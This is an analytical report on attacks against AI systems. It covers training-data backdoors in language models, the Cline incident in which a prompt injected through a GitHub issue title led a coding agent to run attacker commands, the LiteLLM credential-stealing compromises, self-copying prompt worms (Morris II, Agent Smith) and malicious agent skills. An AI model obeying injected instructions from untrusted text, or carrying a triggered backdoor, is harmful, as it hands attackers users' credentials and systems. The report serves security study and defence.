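No one has publicly confirmed that an outsider has planted a harmful backdoor in a leading commercial model through its training data. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case of anyone planting a backdoor, activating it and using it to cause widespread damage. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that attackers had poisoned them by buying expired web addresses, and found none. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), in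 *Poison in the Pipeline*, claim to have poisoned a deployed model, but this is their own account.

Propaganda has reached at least one major model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for material from state-backed campaigns in Common Crawl. By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 English-language pages from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, up from 37 a year earlier. Most were too recent to be in the training data of the model the group tested, Llama 3.1 405B Base, which ended in December 2023. But when the researchers gave the model the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, it reproduced the rest almost word for word.

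DFRLab concludes that attackers have already compromised training data. The test shows that the model memorised a piece of propaganda, but not that it repeats the claim to people who ask ordinary questions. Having many pages in the archive does not guarantee an effect either. A different Russian campaign had nearly 10,000 pages there, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them.

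The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. In Hu and colleagues' study, the poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on capability tests and never ran the malicious command on a standard set of clean requests.

### Why repair can mean retraining

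A programmer who finds a malicious line in ordinary software can delete it, but a backdoor in a model consists of small changes to many parameters, which also encode everything else the model has learned. The developer also may not know what the trigger is.

More training on clean data might remove the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tried this on the language-switching backdoor, it gradually weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. However, Microsoft cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether the backdoor is gone.

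The surest solution is to remove the poisoned documents and train the model again, if the developer can find them. Going back to an earlier saved version may not avoid much retraining, because the poison is scattered throughout the data. If 250 documents are placed at random, the first one appears on average after only 0.4% of training. The backdoor itself forms later, a little over halfway through training for the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study, so a developer might be able to restart from about the halfway point and leave out the remaining poison. The researchers did not test this.

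Graf and colleagues' computing records allow a rough estimate of the cost of retraining a model. Training their 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 52 billion tokens took nine hours on four servers. If each server had eight graphics processors, as is usual, that is 288 processor-hours. Computing needs grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens would need about 50 times as much, or 14,400 processor-hours. At a hypothetical $2.50 per processor-hour, retraining it would cost $36,000.

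At 20 tokens per parameter, the cost of retraining grows with the square of the model's size, because a model twice as large also needs twice as much text. A model 100 times the size of the 13-billion-parameter one would cost about $360 million to retrain. If an attacker needs the same number of documents at every size, attacking the larger model would cost no more than attacking the smaller one.

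A company that runs a model on its own servers can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without removing it, so DFRLab overstates the case when it calls a full retrain the only fix. If the company knows the trigger, it can block requests that contain the trigger. This would be impractical if the trigger were a common file path, but the company can still stop the agent from carrying out the harmful action. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before an agent runs them, restricting its access and asking the user to confirm risky steps. These measures work even if nobody knows the trigger, although checking commands would not prevent a biased answer.

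As with jailbreaks, the developer can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Companies that fine-tuned the old version for their products will also have to fine-tune the retrained one.

| Figure | Gibberish backdoor with 250 documents | Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Unknown; perhaps 190,000 attempted comments, or $1,900 at a hypothetical one cent each | About $60 a year in 2023 |
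| Marginal cost | $0 per further user, plus the cost of delivering the trigger if users don't supply it themselves | $0 per further download |
| Number exposed | None outside the laboratory; in a real attack, all users of the model and perhaps of its derivatives | At least ten downloads a month, had anyone carried out the attack |
| Number known to be harmed | None, since this was a test | None; the researchers served no poisoned images |
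| Time until repair | Unknown; possibly until the developer retrains the model, and never for old downloaded copies | Unknown; depends on whether those who download the dataset check the images |

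## The Cline incident: from one issue title to 4,000 installations

An infected web page reaches many people only if many agents read it, but in February 2026 an instruction that only one agent had to read led to about 4,000 downloads of tampered software. The agent belonged to Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding assistant of the same name. The attack spread so far because of what that agent's permissions gave access to.

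### From a bug report to the release credentials

Cline develops its assistant on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone with a free account can open an "issue" there, which is a public bug report or feature request. On 21 December 2025, Cline set up an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort new issues and reply to them.

The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) found a flaw in this arrangement within days and later described it in *Clinejection*. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, the issue's title became part of the agent's instructions, and the agent could run commands. A user could therefore choose the commands by wording the title cleverly. Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository (the project's collection of code), and Claude followed the instructions in the title every time.

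The agent had access to little worth stealing. It ran in a temporary environment, could read the code but not change it, and had no credentials for publishing software. The only secret it could reach directly was the key Cline used to pay Anthropic for the model.

However, the agent and Cline's other automated jobs shared a cache, which stores files so that jobs don't have to download them again. One of these jobs published a test version of Cline every night using files from the cache. An attacker who controlled the sorting agent could replace those files, wait for the nightly job to load them, and copy the job's publishing credentials. Replacing the files had become much easier a month earlier, when GitHub began clearing overfull caches immediately instead of once a day.

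Anyone with the credentials for publishing Cline's nightly test versions could also publish its ordinary releases. The services that distribute Cline tie each credential to a publisher or a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both.

### Unanswered reports

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the company's security address on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

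By then, someone had probably already stolen the credentials. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the attack from archived GitHub activity. Khan had run the tests in a public repository. On 28 January, an unknown user copied Cline's repository and, 12 minutes later, opened an issue whose title closely resembled one of Khan's tests. The user closed it within minutes, renamed it "user error", and opened and closed further issues until 31 January. Khan found signs of a tampered cache in nightly jobs that failed between 31 January and 3 February.

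Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to eight days after Khan's article was published. The tampered release appeared then, but if Bargury is right, the theft happened before the article was published, and the attacker learned the method from Khan's public tests. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Khan called the sorting agent the most obvious way in but was not certain that the attacker had used it, and nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

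### The credential that still worked

Cline began replacing its credentials on 9 February. The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a marketplace for code-editor extensions. Khan forwarded the warning to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing credential and found no unauthorised releases.

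Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. A token works like a password for automated systems, and the exposed one was still valid. Cline had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list this one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which lets people run the assistant from a terminal. Apart from the version number, the only change from the previous release was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the tampered one as deprecated at 11:30, according to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026).

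The security company StepSecurity had flagged the release much earlier, after 14 minutes, according to Likhith (2026) in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. Cline normally published through an automated process that leaves a verifiable record of where each version came from, but this version had none. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, adds that Cline had apparently adopted this safer process without disabling the older kind of token.

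### Where Khan and Cline differ

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) matches Khan's account of how the attack worked, acknowledges the report of 1 January and admits that Cline deleted the wrong token. But it omits Khan's three follow-up messages, the warning of 10 February and Cline's assurance the next day. Khan's timeline shows that Cline had a specific warning a week before the attacker used the surviving token, whereas someone who read only the post-mortem would think that the token had gone unnoticed until then. In a later email to Khan, Cline accepted that it should have investigated more carefully.

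It is unclear whether the OpenVSX credential still worked on 10 February. The anonymous sender claimed that it did, whereas Cline says it had successfully replaced the credential the day before. Cline's audit found no unauthorised versions of the extension. This is consistent with Cline's account, but would also be true if the credential still worked and the attacker did not use it.

### Why each flaw looked minor

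The attack needed several weaknesses, and none of them looks very serious alone.

| Weakness | What it allows without the others |
|---|---|
| The sorting agent obeys an issue title | Running commands in a temporary environment and misusing Cline's Anthropic key |
| The agent and the release job share a cache | Nothing, unless the attacker can already run commands in one of Cline's jobs |
| Test credentials can publish finished software | Nothing, unless someone steals them |
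| The exposed npm token remains valid | Nothing, unless someone has copied it |

An assessor who looked only at the sorting agent would count one victim, Cline, which might face a larger bill from Anthropic and send users some misleading replies. Together, however, the flaws let anyone with a GitHub account publish software to Cline's users. The attacker spent only the effort needed to manipulate the first agent but reached everyone who trusted the final release.

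To estimate how far an attack on an agent could spread, one therefore has to trace everything the agent can reach through its permissions, including other systems that trust its output or share its storage. Evaluations of the model alone miss these connections. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) compared three simulated tests of agent security with real runs on GitHub. Of 69 possible attack routes, 14 worked in the real runs. AgentDojo, on which Chen and colleagues tested their defence, identified four of the 14, and the other two simulations identified none. In some cases, the model followed the injected command in the simulation too, but the simulated machine had no stored credential to give away, so the test recorded the attack as a failure. The tests were not designed for GitHub, and Isbarov and colleagues think a more detailed simulation would do better.

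This kind of attack chain is also easy to break, because removing one link is enough. Khan recommended removing the sorting agent's ability to run commands, stopping release jobs from using the cache, and giving test versions separate credentials. Any one of these measures would have kept the attacker from reaching the finished software, even if the agent had still followed malicious instructions in issue titles.

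Other projects have also exposed AI agents to text from strangers. Wang, Hou and colleagues examined 13,392 automated GitHub jobs that use AI and confirmed 496 exploitable cases in 440 repositories (*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, 2026). In 87% of these cases, the attacker's text could enter through the title or body of an issue, and in 62% it could influence commands or other tools. How many people each case endangers depends on what the repository publishes and whether an attacker could reach the credentials through the job.

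Khan's difficulty in getting a reply was not unusual either. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 previously unknown cases in repositories that seemed to be in use. Of these, 102 had no private way to report the problem. By the time they wrote the paper, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

### What 4,000 downloads means

StepSecurity's figure of about 4,000 downloads is close to the tool's ordinary traffic. The security company Socket put that traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, in a report that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reproduces. At that rate, eight hours would bring about 4,300. The attacker apparently did nothing to attract victims, so the number of downloads depended on how long the release stayed up:

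downloads of the tampered version ≈ normal downloads per hour × hours until withdrawal

At about 500 downloads an hour, there would have been only about 120 if Cline had withdrawn the release when StepSecurity's system flagged it.

The number of affected people is uncertain. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats the headline of a blog post by the security firm grith.ai, which counts each download as a computer. But downloads overstate the number of people, as in the npm attack of September 2025, and some never lead to an installation. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so at least some downloads did lead to installations in this case.

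### Why the harm was small

OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the tampered release only installed it. Plate found that the release did not start the background service that OpenClaw runs through, and thought the attack was more like a prank. A reader on LWN pointed out that OpenClaw also does nothing until someone connects it to a language model.

Others describe the danger in stronger terms. Likhith calls OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because it can read files and credentials, run commands and survive a restart. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that thousands of systems had received a rogue copy "with full system access". Both accounts describe what OpenClaw can do once somebody has set it up and started it. Likhith also mentions a critical flaw in older versions, but the release installed the latest version. Plate's assessment therefore better describes what happened to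 users.

Cline says nobody accessed or stole user data, and no one has publicly reported a loss. Users still had to find and remove a program they had not asked for, and companies may have spent time checking their computers.

The attacker's motive is unknown. Bargury suspects the attacker was a bug hunter who wanted to demonstrate the flaw, partly because the same user had just tested a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. Bargury found no sign of a malicious campaign.

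Whatever the attacker's motive, users escaped harm mostly because of what the attacker chose to install. The attacker could as easily have added an instruction to install a program that steals passwords as one to install OpenClaw. Cline's defences limited how long the release was available and protected the other publishing credentials, but they did not determine what the release contained.

### What the same access allowed

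The attacker could have used the npm token to send malware to the same people. It would again have been downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours, but each download could have exposed a programmer's passwords, access keys and source code. A less conspicuous change might also have stayed up longer, with about 13,000 more downloads each day.

An attack through the editor extension could have reached far more people. On 30 January 2026, in *5M installs, $1M Open Source Grant program*, Cline announced that its assistant had passed five million installations across several editors. Many editors update extensions automatically, so a malicious version would have reached users who did nothing. The nightly job also had access to the credentials for publishing the extension. If the attacker copied those credentials around the end of January, they could have published a malicious version at any time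 until Cline replaced the credentials on 9 February.

Five million is an upper limit because it includes users of the JetBrains editors, for which Cline has separate credentials that the flaw never exposed. People can also have several installations, turn off automatic updates or keep their computers switched off until the company withdraws the release. Even if only a tenth of the installations had updated in time, that would be 500,000, or 125 times the number of downloads on 17 February. The potential reach has grown since then, as Cline later said that more than 11 million developers had installed its extension for the VS Code editor.

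GitHub's advisory rates the incident's severity as low, while OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the release under "Malicious code in cline". Bargury objects to the low rating because an outsider had gained the power to publish Cline's software. The rating reasonably describes what this release did to users, but it would be a poor guide to how urgently Cline should have responded to Khan's report in January, when nobody knew what an attacker would choose to install.

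### What the attack cost

The attacker needed a GitHub account, which is free. Khan had already found the flaw, written an issue title that worked, and published a free tool that automates cache tampering. Cline paid for the agent's computing, and npm distributed the result.

No one knows how long the attacker worked. They opened the first issue 12 minutes after copying the repository, so they had probably prepared in advance. They opened more issues over the next three days, so the first attempt was probably not enough. Ten hours is a plausible guess. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the attack would have cost $1,000, or 25 cents per download. If a malicious extension had reached all five million installations, the same work would have cost 0.02 cents per installation.

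| Figure | Cline incident |
|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Close to a free GitHub account and some hours of work; this is an inference from the attacker's public activity |
| Marginal cost | $0 per further download |
| Number exposed | Everyone who installed or updated the command-line tool during about eight hours, with about 4,000 downloads; potentially up to five million installations through the extension |
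| Number known to be harmed | None, apart from the unwanted installation of OpenClaw on an unknown number of computers |
| Time until repair | 50 days for the flaw in the sorting agent, including 39 after Khan's first report; about eight hours for the tampered release |

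## LiteLLM and agent skills: malicious code sent through trusted channels

The person who hijacked Cline's release installed a harmless program on users' computers. Five weeks later, on 24 March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP gained the same kind of access to a far more popular package and used it to steal passwords and access keys.

The package was LiteLLM, a free Python library that lets a program connect to more than 100 language models through the same interface. Programmers and their automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reported that LiteLLM was in 36% of cloud environments. It is an attractive target because it connects a company's software to its AI providers, so it often has access to the keys for all of them.

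### A chain of stolen credentials

The attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner. Its maker, Aqua Security, had disclosed an earlier break-in on 1 March and started replacing its credentials, but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to a statement by Aqua in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, the intruder could have copied the new credentials using an old one that still worked.

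On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of its GitHub add-on, so projects that specified an older version by its label could also receive the malicious code (Datadog Security Labs, *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI*, 2026). The code searched each machine it ran on for credentials and sent them to the attackers.

One of these credentials was LiteLLM's token for publishing on PyPI. The attackers used it to release two altered versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both stole passwords, cloud access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and installed a program that regularly checked for more code to run. Three days later, the attackers did much the same to telnyx, a package for telephone services.

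The attackers had already broken into Aqua, so they did not need to find a flaw in LiteLLM. Each credential they gained from that break-in let them attack another product with little more work than preparing a release. The up-front effort behind the whole campaign is unknown, but they could spread it over every package they reached.

### Forty-six minutes or two and a half hours

The best-known figures come from *LiteLLM Hack* by FutureSearch, an AI company whose engineers discovered the attack. It reports 46,996 downloads of the two versions in 46 minutes, from 10:39 until PyPI quarantined them at 11:25. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders Dholakia and Jaff (2026), gives a similar exposure time of about 40 minutes.

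Other accounts give a much longer period. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) gives at least two hours, and an alert from NHS Digital (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and reports more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figures are the most credible, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and keeps the records. It received the first report of malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is 11:58 at the earliest. FutureSearch puts the quarantine at 11:25, about half an hour before that report. Counting 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload of the second version puts the quarantine at 13:24, almost exactly two hours later than FutureSearch's time, so FutureSearch may have got the hour wrong.

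FutureSearch's count of 46,996 downloads can still be correct for the period it covers. It works out at about 1,020 downloads a minute, compared with an average of about 780 a minute over the longer period. If it is correct, those downloads are the first part of PyPI's 119,000, and using the smaller number for the whole attack understates the total by more than half.

### Who received the altered versions

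Programmers can install a particular version of a package or accept the latest one. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations used whichever version was latest, which was malicious for those two and a half hours.

Many people who installed LiteLLM had never asked for it. A package can list other packages that it needs, and the installer fetches those as well. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM in this way:

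| Versions of LiteLLM that the package accepts | Packages | Open to the altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| Any version above a minimum | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range that includes the altered versions | 383 | Yes |
| A range that excludes them | 74 | No |
| One safe version only | 209 | No |

Of the 2,337 packages, 2,054 (88%) would have accepted an altered version. This figure measures exposure, since a package counts even if nobody installed it that morning. But FutureSearch did not trace chains in which one package needs a second package that needs LiteLLM.

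FutureSearch was itself a victim of such an indirect installation. Its report, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), describes how a plugin in an engineer's code editor installed the altered LiteLLM. A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the computer crashed, which led the engineer to investigate. Without that bug, the theft would have been silent, and the altered versions could have stayed available longer.

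The attackers also seem to have tried to keep the malicious versions available. After users opened a public discussion of the problem on GitHub, hundreds of automated accounts flooded it with meaningless comments. FutureSearch cites an analysis that found a 76% overlap between these accounts and those that had earlier drowned out warnings about Trivy. Such comments take little effort to post, but at 780 downloads a minute, delaying the response by ten minutes would allow 7,800 more downloads.

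### From downloads to victims

Downloading the malware did not always run it. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the part of LiteLLM that companies use to run a shared server, so a programmer who never used that part was safe. Version 1.82.8 ran the code whenever Python started on the machine. FutureSearch estimates that the code ran during installation for everyone who used pip, the standard installer, which accounted for 23,142 of the 46,996 downloads, or about half.

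Even counting only the downloads that ran the malware overstates the number of victims, as in the npm attack of September 2025. Software companies commonly test every change to their code on a fresh temporary computer, so a team that makes 50 changes in a morning may download LiteLLM 50 times. If the malware runs each time, it steals mostly the same credentials from one company 50 times.

The stolen data allows a better estimate of how many organisations were affected. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (August 2026) analysed an archive of 433,909 files that the attackers had collected. The company, which tracks stolen credentials, traced 118,829 sets of data from automated build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. That is an average of about 48 sets per domain, so counting each set as a separate victim would overstate the number of organisations by the same factor.

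The 118,829 sets and PyPI's 119,000 downloads measure different things, although the numbers are close. Hudson Rock describes the archive as data from both LiteLLM and Trivy, so it is unclear how many of the 2,488 organisations lost data through LiteLLM. The count of organisations is also incomplete. GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) points out that many of the sets contain no email address, domain or computer name, so nobody can identify or warn their owners.

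Some published totals are less reliable. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* cites an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the attack may have exposed 434,000 automated build systems. That figure almost equals the number of files in the archive, but a single system can produce many files. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* (2026) repeats an early figure of 500,000 stolen credentials, which doesn't show the number of victims either, because one computer can hold dozens of credentials.

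The 2,488 organisations are best described as compromised, because the attackers had their data. It is unknown how many suffered further losses. Hudson Rock suggests the stolen data helps explain recent ransomware attacks. Within days of its analysis, the company had notified more than 250 organisations. FutureSearch says it suffered minimal damage.

### How the npm worm spread

Between the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, the same group released a worm, a program that spreads from one system to the next without anyone directing it. Like Cline's tampered release, it spread through npm.

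According to Datadog Security Labs, the worm searched each infected machine for npm tokens and checked which packages each token could publish. It then released a new version of each of those packages with itself inside, keeping the original description so that nothing looked different. When another programmer installed one of these packages, the worm repeated the process on that programmer's machine.

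By 20 March, the worm was in 28 packages from one publisher, 16 from another and at least three more elsewhere. Datadog's later list of affected npm packages has more than 60 entries. Its researchers think this is when the attackers began "automating the next compromise".

Whether a worm like this keeps growing depends on how many new packages each infected package leads to:

new packages per infected package = machines that install it × share that hold a token × new packages each token can publish

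Suppose 100 machines install each infected package before the registry removes it, 2% of those machines hold a token, and each token can publish five packages that are not yet infected. Each infected package then leads to ten more, so the worm spreads from one package to ten, then a hundred, then a thousand, without further work by the attacker. If only 0.1% of the machines hold a token, each infected package leads to only half a package on average, and the worm dies out.

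These inputs are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. But the formula suggests why the worm infected whole families of packages at once. A company's token can often be used to publish all of its packages, so a single theft yielded 28 packages in one case. This also limits the worm's growth, because stealing a second token from the same company gives it no more packages to infect.

The cost formula assumes that the attacker chooses the number of targets, n, and spends m on each. A worm's victims supply the computing and credentials for the next round, so m is zero and the attacker doesn't control n. Attackers don't always want to give up that control. The worm spread mostly through the internal packages of a few companies, whereas the attackers reached LiteLLM, which is installed millions of times a week, by choosing one valuable credential and using it themselves.

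Attackers can also decide how much harm to do after they have reached their victims. The npm worm ran whatever code the attackers' server supplied. On 22 March the server began supplying a script that erased a machine's files if the machine appeared to be in Iran and otherwise installed a backdoor. An assessment of the worm's severity made on 21 March would have been out of date a day later, even though the infected packages had not changed.

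Later attacks infected more packages. In one known as Mini Shai-Hulud, on 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM (2026). LiteLLM was not affected that time.

### Prompts that copy themselves

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi had already shown in 2024 that text or images can spread between AI agents in a similar way. Their worm, Morris II, targeted simulated email assistants that search old messages for useful material before writing a reply. The attacker sends an email instructing the assistant to include that same instruction in its reply, along with private information from the mailbox. The assistant that receives the reply stores it, and may later retrieve it and follow the same instruction. The researchers also built a filter that recognised every copy of the worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless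 messages.

In *Agent Smith*, also from 2024, Gu, Zheng and colleagues used an image instead of text. They simulated up to a million agents that all ran the same open-weight model and chatted in random pairs. In each pair, one agent picked an image from its memory and asked the other about it, and the other saved the image. The researchers altered one image so that an agent that retrieved it would give harmful answers and tend to choose it for its next conversation.

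A short equation describes the spread. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks the question, and γ the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. A healthy agent is on the answering side half the time and meets a carrier with probability c, so

change in c per round = β × c × (1 − c) / 2 − γ × c

The image spreads from a small start only if β is greater than 2γ. With β close to 1 and no recovery, the number of carriers grows by about 50% per round at first, so a single carrier becomes about 3,300 after 20 rounds. A defence can stop the spread without protecting every agent if it pushes β below 2γ, for instance by making agents discard suspicious images quickly.

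Both experiments gave the attack favourable conditions. In *Agent Smith*, every agent had the same weaknesses and constantly exchanged messages with unfamiliar agents. TeamPCP's worm used ordinary code and real publishing tokens, so it did not depend on a model following its instructions. A self-copying prompt needs every model along the way to follow it, and the chance of that falls quickly with each step. If each model does so 10% of the time, the prompt must reach more than ten new agents from each infected one to keep spreading.

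### Skills that changed after people installed them

Agent skills give attackers a newer way into people's computers. A skill is a downloadable set of instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a particular task. An agent follows a skill's instructions much as it follows its owner's, so an attacker who controls a popular skill does not have to trick the model with hidden text.

In early 2026, Koi's *ClawHavoc* found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, or about 12%. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills and the count of malicious ones to 824. OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot Skills Ganked Your Crypto* reports that 386 of the malicious skills it found there used the same control server. The attackers could publish another skill by doing little more than writing a new description. Neither Koi's count nor OpenSourceMalware's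 includes installations, so many skills may not mean many victims.

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* revealed a campaign with fewer skills and far more installations. On 2 July, an attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its bundled skills. Three days later, the copied skills appeared under a name close to the original on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. At that stage they were harmless and worked as described.

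On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide. An agent that followed it would download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords and access keys. That day the leading skill was eighth on the registry's trending list, with 7,800 installations, and six related skills had 46,600 between them. By the time Zenity noticed the campaign on 1 August, the total had passed 1.7 million.

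Zenity stresses that this total is not a count of people and that it does not know how many people there were. Several of the skills each showed close to 300,000 installations, as one would expect if people usually installed the whole set at once. Six such counters add up to about 1.7 million, so the total could come from fewer than 300,000 installations of the full set, and from even fewer people if some installed it repeatedly.

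The number of compromised machines is probably even smaller. The main skill files contained no malicious command. They directed the agent to the setup guide only when it had to install or start Paperclip, so an agent that used the skills for something else might never have opened the guide. Copies installed before 11 July were also clean, though some agents may have fetched the altered files later.

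The same attacker tried PyPI twice that month, and security researchers caught the malicious packages within two hours the first time and within one hour the second. The skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days after they turned malicious, partly because defenders have spent years learning to scan packages for malicious code, whereas the dangerous part of these skills was a few lines of installation instructions in a secondary document. The skills had also reached the trending list while they were still harmless.

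TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity found dozens of malicious or dangerous skills beyond this campaign, and hundreds of empty package names that someone seemed to be reserving for later.

### The test that reached 26,000 agents

A skill can become dangerous even if its text never changes. The security company AIR demonstrated this in a June 2026 test, which Antipov (2026) describes in *26 000 ИИ-агентов скачали «полезный инструмент»* on the Russian site SecurityLab.

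AIR wrote a skill described as a way to build web pages with a Google design tool, and submitted it to a GitHub collection of 156 skills. The collection had about 36,000 stars, which are similar to likes. The maintainers accepted the skill within days, and AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, designers and salespeople. The skill contained an instruction for the agent to follow the installation steps on a website that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR.

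At first, the site forwarded visitors to Google's real documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with an instruction to download and run a script. The script only reported the user's email address, but a criminal's script could have stolen files. Security scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those connected to skills.sh, had approved the skill because they checked its files but not the page it linked to.

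AIR estimates that about 26,000 agents installed the skill, some of them in company accounts. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed this and that AIR sells a service for distributing skills safely, so it benefits from a high estimate. The figure is also for installations, so some of those agents may not have run the script.

Unlike the attackers in the other cases, AIR paid for part of its reach through advertising. It has not published how much it spent. If, for example, advertising cost $1 per installation, reaching 26,000 agents would cost $26,000. A criminal might consider that cheap for access to company files, but the cost rises with each installation, so the attack would lose money if the average victim were worth less than $1. The copied Paperclip skills avoided this cost by using the original's reputation and the registry's trending list.

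A company's own website can direct agents to malicious code. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reported on a Pandex study of 8,565 files that websites publish to guide visiting agents. The researchers found 237 references to packages or web addresses that were outdated, misspelt or unclaimed. Anyone could register some of these names and control what agents received when they followed the instructions. When the researchers published test packages, an agent ran one within four minutes. They also found a case in which someone had already used this method to distribute real malware.

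### LiteLLM's second compromise

On 21 October 2026, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to May, when someone at the company accidentally put a master key for an internal tool in a public repository. The company soon removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but never did.

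On 10 October, an unidentified attacker used the key to enter the tool, which ran AI agents that proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. The agents had a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account. The attacker took this token and used it to collect tokens from two engineers. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week so that any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as the other.

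The altered version was on PyPI for 1 hour and 43 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites a Wiz figure of about 49,000 downloads in that time. That is about 480 a minute, well below the rate in March. More users may have set their installs to a specific version since then, but the time of day and other factors could also explain the drop.

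FutureSearch argued that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the March attack. Under this system, PyPI accepts a package only from the project's own automated release process. FutureSearch was probably right, because a stolen PyPI token was enough in March. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers afterwards, but in October the attacker had owner-level access and took over the release process, so LiteLLM's own systems built, signed and published the malicious version. The safeguard made the October attack more laborious, but it also made the malicious release look genuine.

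No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach from the October release. But within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense.

### Repair, one victim at a time

PyPI's quarantine stopped new infections in March, but it did not help machines that had already installed the malware. Datadog Security Labs warns that going back to a clean version of LiteLLM is not enough. Victims also have to find the program the malware left behind, replace every credential the machine could reach, check any software released from it, and rebuild important systems from scratch.

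With this kind of attack, the total cost of repairs therefore grows with the number of victims, while the attackers' costs stay the same. If each of the 2,488 organisations in Hudson Rock's analysis needed 40 hours of work at $100 an hour, the repairs would cost about $10 million in total. A company has to do this work even if the thieves never look at its data, so the harm begins before anyone steals money or misuses a key.

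Victims have little time to replace stolen credentials. In October, the attackers were trying them out less than three hours after PyPI froze the release. Many organisations learn of the theft much later. Hudson Rock published its analysis of the March data in August, almost five months after the attack. Owners who can't be identified from the data may never hear of the theft, and their credentials will work until they happen to replace them.

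Incomplete repairs led directly to further attacks. Aqua replaced its credentials but left some old ones valid for a few days, and TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through Aqua's Trivy scanner. Cline deleted the wrong token. LiteLLM deleted the file containing its master key but left the key working for more than four months. Each company knew its credential was exposed, and its failed repair put everyone who trusted its software at risk.

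Skills have the same problem. Vercel and GitHub removed the malicious Paperclip skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but copies may remain in other collections and on users' machines. Each user has to delete their own copies and, if the malicious program may have run, replace any credentials it could have stolen.

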